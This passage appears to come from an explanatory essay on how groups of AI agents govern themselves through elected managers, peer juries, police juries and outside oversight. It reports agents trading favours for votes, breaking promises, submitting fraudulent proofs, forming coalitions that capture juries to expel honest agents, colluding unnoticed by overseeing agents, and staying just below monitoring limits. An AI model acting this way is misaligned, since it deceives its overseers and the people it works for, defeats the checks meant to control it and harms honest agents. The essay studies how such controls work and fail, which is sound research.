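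The manager saw each agent's contribution, while the workers saw only the total. Each round, the manager could spend up to 10 tokens of its own earnings on fines and another 10 on rewards. Each token spent on a fine took 3 tokens from the target, and each token spent on a reward gave the target 3. A worker gained 13.6 tokens by keeping 20 instead of contributing them, so the maximum total fine of 30 tokens was enough to deter one free-rider, or two if the manager divided it equally, but not three.

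Every five rounds, the manager defended its record, the candidates made speeches and sent private offers, and all five agents voted. In groups made up of copies of one model, the first manager elected in each group won every later election, 27 in all. In mixed groups, the manager changed in 4 of 48 elections, each time between Claude and Grok.

Votes were not unanimous. The incumbent manager often won because the challengers split the opposition. For example, with five voters, an incumbent with two votes beats three challengers with one vote each. A group could avoid this by first voting on whether to keep the manager, and choosing a successor only if the manager loses that vote.

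These results don't show that agents would keep a corrupt manager. In the mixed groups with elected managers, agents contributed something in 99 to 100% of cases, so voters had little reason to replace their managers. A better test would be to install a manager that takes bribes or fines honest workers and see whether the group votes it out.

Paying the manager a salary encouraged agents to trade favours for votes. Without a salary, only Claude and Qwen offered such deals. When the post paid 5 extra tokens per round, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok also did so, and Qwen's rate rose from 12 to 26 offers per 100 agent-rounds (one agent playing one round). GPT-4o made no offers in either case. The parties kept only 18% of the deals that Seyedin and colleagues could trace from the vote to the reward.

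Seyedin and colleagues also varied who could see punishments and counted how often agents promised one contribution but made a clearly different one. Claude, GPT-4o and Grok broke no promises when everyone saw the manager's fines and reasons, but broke 2.0%, 2.4% and 4.3% respectively when agents lost tokens without learning who had fined them or why. DeepSeek broke none under any rule, and Qwen broke more than a fifth whether or not fines were visible. Gemini broke more promises when only the target saw the fine (11.3%) than when the fine was anonymous (7.3%).

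With only five trials per condition, most of these differences are too small to rely on. They also don't contradict the result on bribery, because broken promises are a different measure from contributions, and publishing a manager's reasons for a fine may have a different effect from publishing that a leader takes bribes.

Their most striking claim, that a manager with the power to punish raised Grok's cooperation from 16% to 100%, is weaker than it looks. The agents in the groups with managers could also talk to each other, while those in the comparison groups could not. In another experiment, communication alone raised Grok's cooperation from 4.5% to about 95%. Results also varied widely between experiments. With neither communication nor a manager, Gemini cooperated 96% of the time in one set of runs and 55.5% in another.

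A fairer comparison uses mixed groups that could all communicate. Without a manager, cooperation was 9 to 19.5 percentage points lower in groups that included Qwen, the least cooperative model, but only half a point lower in the group that didn't. A manager therefore seems to help most when a group has a persistent free-rider.

Voters may also choose a poor manager if they judge candidates by their contributions. Grok contributed little when it played without a manager, but groups did well when it managed them. GPT-4o contributed reliably but was among the weaker elected managers, partly because it rarely used its power to fine or reward.

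*Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) reports better results from elections. In a game with a shared resource, elected leadership gave the best group welfare and survival. The two studies are compatible, because elections might help a group by giving it a leader, even if they rarely remove one.

### Juries

A jury spreads the decision over several agents, so a deviant can't control it by bribing just one. In early December 2026, Google DeepMind published *AI Agents Can Self-Govern*, which tested juries. According to EconoTimes' *AI Agents Caught Every Fraudulent Proof Until Coalitions Captured Peer Juries* (2026), 100 agents worked on 71 mathematical conjectures written in Lean 4, a language in which software can check a proof. Most of the agents ran on two versions of Gemini 4. The researchers ran more than 200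 simulations under 37 conditions.

Without governance, between 44% and 50% of all proofs were fraudulent, and these accumulated in the agents' shared library. With governance, the agents retracted every fraudulent proof and expelled every offender, and they punished no honest agents. Nobody had specifically told them to monitor each other. The task made enforcement easier because software can help to settle whether a proof is valid, while a jury judging a design review or a forecast has no such help.

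The system failed when a dishonest coalition made up about half the group. The coalition took over the peer juries and used them to remove honest agents. Independent juries and designated "police" juries resisted these takeovers better.

Some arithmetic shows why half is a dangerous share. Suppose a group draws five jurors at random and decides by majority, so the coalition controls the jury if it gets at least three seats. If a share d of the agents is dishonest, the chance of this is

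10d³(1 − d)² + 5d⁴(1 − d) + d⁵.

When 30% of agents are dishonest, the three terms are 0.132, 0.028 and 0.002, which add up to about 16%. When 50% are dishonest, the total is exactly 50%. The table compares this with choosing one leader at random and with a larger jury.

| Dishonest agents in the group | Dishonest leader | Dishonest majority on a jury of 5 | Dishonest majority on a jury of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
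| 10% | 10% | 0.9% | Less than 0.1% |
| 30% | 30% | 16% | 5% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 60% | 68% | 79% |

A jury is safer than a single leader as long as most agents are honest, and a larger jury is safer still. Once most agents are dishonest, adding jurors makes the jury less safe.

A coalition can also become stronger with each case it wins. If 50 of 100 agents are dishonest and their juries expel ten honest agents, the coalition's share rises to 56% and its chance of controlling the next jury to about 60%. A smaller coalition can succeed by bringing the same charge repeatedly. If 30% of agents are dishonest, an honest agent tried by ten separate juries has an 83% chance of facing at least one with a dishonest majority. The group therefore needs a rule against retrying an agent on the same evidence.

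### Changing the number of votes

A group can make wrongful convictions rarer by requiring more than three votes out of five to convict. The next table assumes that 30% of agents are dishonest, that honest jurors always judge correctly, and that dishonest jurors always convict honest agents and acquit deviants.

| Votes needed to convict | Honest agent convicted | Deviant acquitted |
|---|---|---|
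| 3 of 5 | 16% | 16% |
| 4 of 5 | 3% | 47% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.2% | 83% |

In the deterrence condition, the gap between p and q is 0.67 with three votes, 0.50 with four and 0.17 with five. If every agent goes on trial equally often and free-riding gains 5 points per trial, the penalty has to be at least 7.4 points with three votes, 10 with four and 30 with five. A simple majority is therefore best for deterrence with small fines. Requiring four votes makes more sense for expulsion, where a mistake is hard to undo.

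When half of the agents are dishonest, a jury is as likely to convict an honest agent as it is to convict a deviant, whether conviction takes three, four or five votes. The same symmetry makes voting on answers fail when deviants make up half of the group.

### Independent juries and police

How a group selects its jurors can matter as much as how many it has. Suppose 30 of 100 agents belong to a dishonest coalition and jurors volunteer. If all 30 coalition members volunteer but only 20 honest agents do, the coalition makes up 60% of the volunteers and controls 68% of juries. Drawing jurors at random from all 100 agents reduces the share of juries it controls to 16%. The coalition must not be able to predict or influence the draw, so the operator should run it.

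The operator can also draw jurors from outside the group. If only 10% of the outside agents are dishonest, the coalition controls fewer than 1% of juries, even if it makes up half of the group they are judging.

The jurors' errors must be independent too. Suppose 30% of the available models share a flaw that makes them side with the coalition. If each of the five jurors runs on a separately chosen model, most of the jury will have the flaw 16% of the time. If all five are copies of one randomly chosen model, that rises to 30%, so the jury is no safer than a single leader. Using jurors from different developers helps, but less than this calculation suggests, because their models still share many errors.

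A designated police group resists a takeover if the operator appoints its members, because a coalition that grows within the workforce then gains no seats in the police. Police can also specialise, for example by learning how to check proofs. But their membership is fixed, so deviants know whom to bribe or threaten, while randomly drawn jurors serve for only one case. The Luna leaders in the bribery games show that such an appointee may give in to a very small payment. An operator could reduce this risk by rotating the police and blocking private messages between them and the agents they judge.

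### Self-government or an outside authority

Agents in a group can respond to a free-rider faster than an outsider can. In the earlier five-agent game, the group lost 15 points per round to a free-rider, so it would lose 300 points if an operator took 20 rounds to deal with it. Human reviewers also can't read everything that hundreds of agents produce. The agents use each other's work, so they may already know where to look.

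Agents may be able to write useful rules themselves. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), agents that shared a fishery wrote laws as programs, tested them in a sandbox (an isolated copy of the system) and voted on them. When fish were plentiful, this raised the chance from 52.5% to 75% that the group would survive without anyone starving.

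When the fishery could not feed everyone, self-governing agents often drafted laws that would remove some members, then voted them down, and the fishery collapsed. In one test, Rehm had agents vote on the same law with different previews. It passed 8% of the time when the preview named an agent that the law would remove immediately, and 55% when the removal would come only in a later crisis. The agents at risk had not broken any rule, so a group may be more willing to expel a deviant. But voters who hesitate to remove a named colleague could also let a guilty one stay.

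The main argument for an outside authority is that a group can't reliably correct a flaw that most of its members share. More than half of the agents took part in the attack that METR investigated, so most members of a randomly drawn jury would probably have been guilty themselves.

Accountability is another reason. If a jury of agents wrongly expels a firm's agent, the firm can't recover its losses from the jurors, because they own nothing. The register that Blycha and colleagues propose would at least identify who is legally responsible for each juror. Almeida, Filgueiras and Mendonça argue in the Berkman Klein Center's *Governing AI Agents with Democratic ‘Algorithmic Institutions’* (2026) that AI agents act as institutions as well as individual actors. They favour a system with several centres of authority (a "polycentric" system) that brings humans back into the decisions.

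An outside authority can miss misconduct because it sees only what logs and reports contain. If it delegates oversight to another AI agent, that agent may miss misconduct too. Kaushik and colleagues, cited by Baltaji and Varshney, found that overseeing agents failed to flag collusion in public channels.

People can also set limits in advance and let software enforce them. *AgentCity* (2026) describes a system that limits each agent to 40 tool calls per task and freezes any agent whose reasoning strays more than two standard deviations from its assignment. Human adjudicators choose these thresholds. Such software responds immediately and can't be bribed, but an agent that knows the limits can stay just below them. The software may also freeze honest agents. If an honest agent's deviations are normally distributed, about 2.3% of them exceed the limit by chance, so its risk of being frozen at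 some point grows with every check.

A group can combine the speed of self-government with outside review by letting a jury suspend an agent while only the operator can expel it. With 30% dishonest agents and a jury of five that decides by majority, 16% of honest defendants would face suspension. If the operator reviews these cases and corrects nine out of ten mistakes, only 1.6% would be expelled. But reviewing only convictions doesn't catch the 16% of deviants that a dishonest jury acquits.

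To catch those as well, the operator could let any juror appeal. A coalition would then need every seat on the jury to keep a case from the operator. With 30% dishonest agents, only 0.2% of juries would have no honest member, and with 50%, 3% would. However, dishonest jurors could appeal too. With 30% dishonest agents, 83% of juries would include at least one, so the coalition could flood the operator with cases. The operator could discourage this by giving lower priority to appeals from jurors whose earlier appeals failed, much as Ye and Steinhardt's system gives less weight to agents that file false reports.
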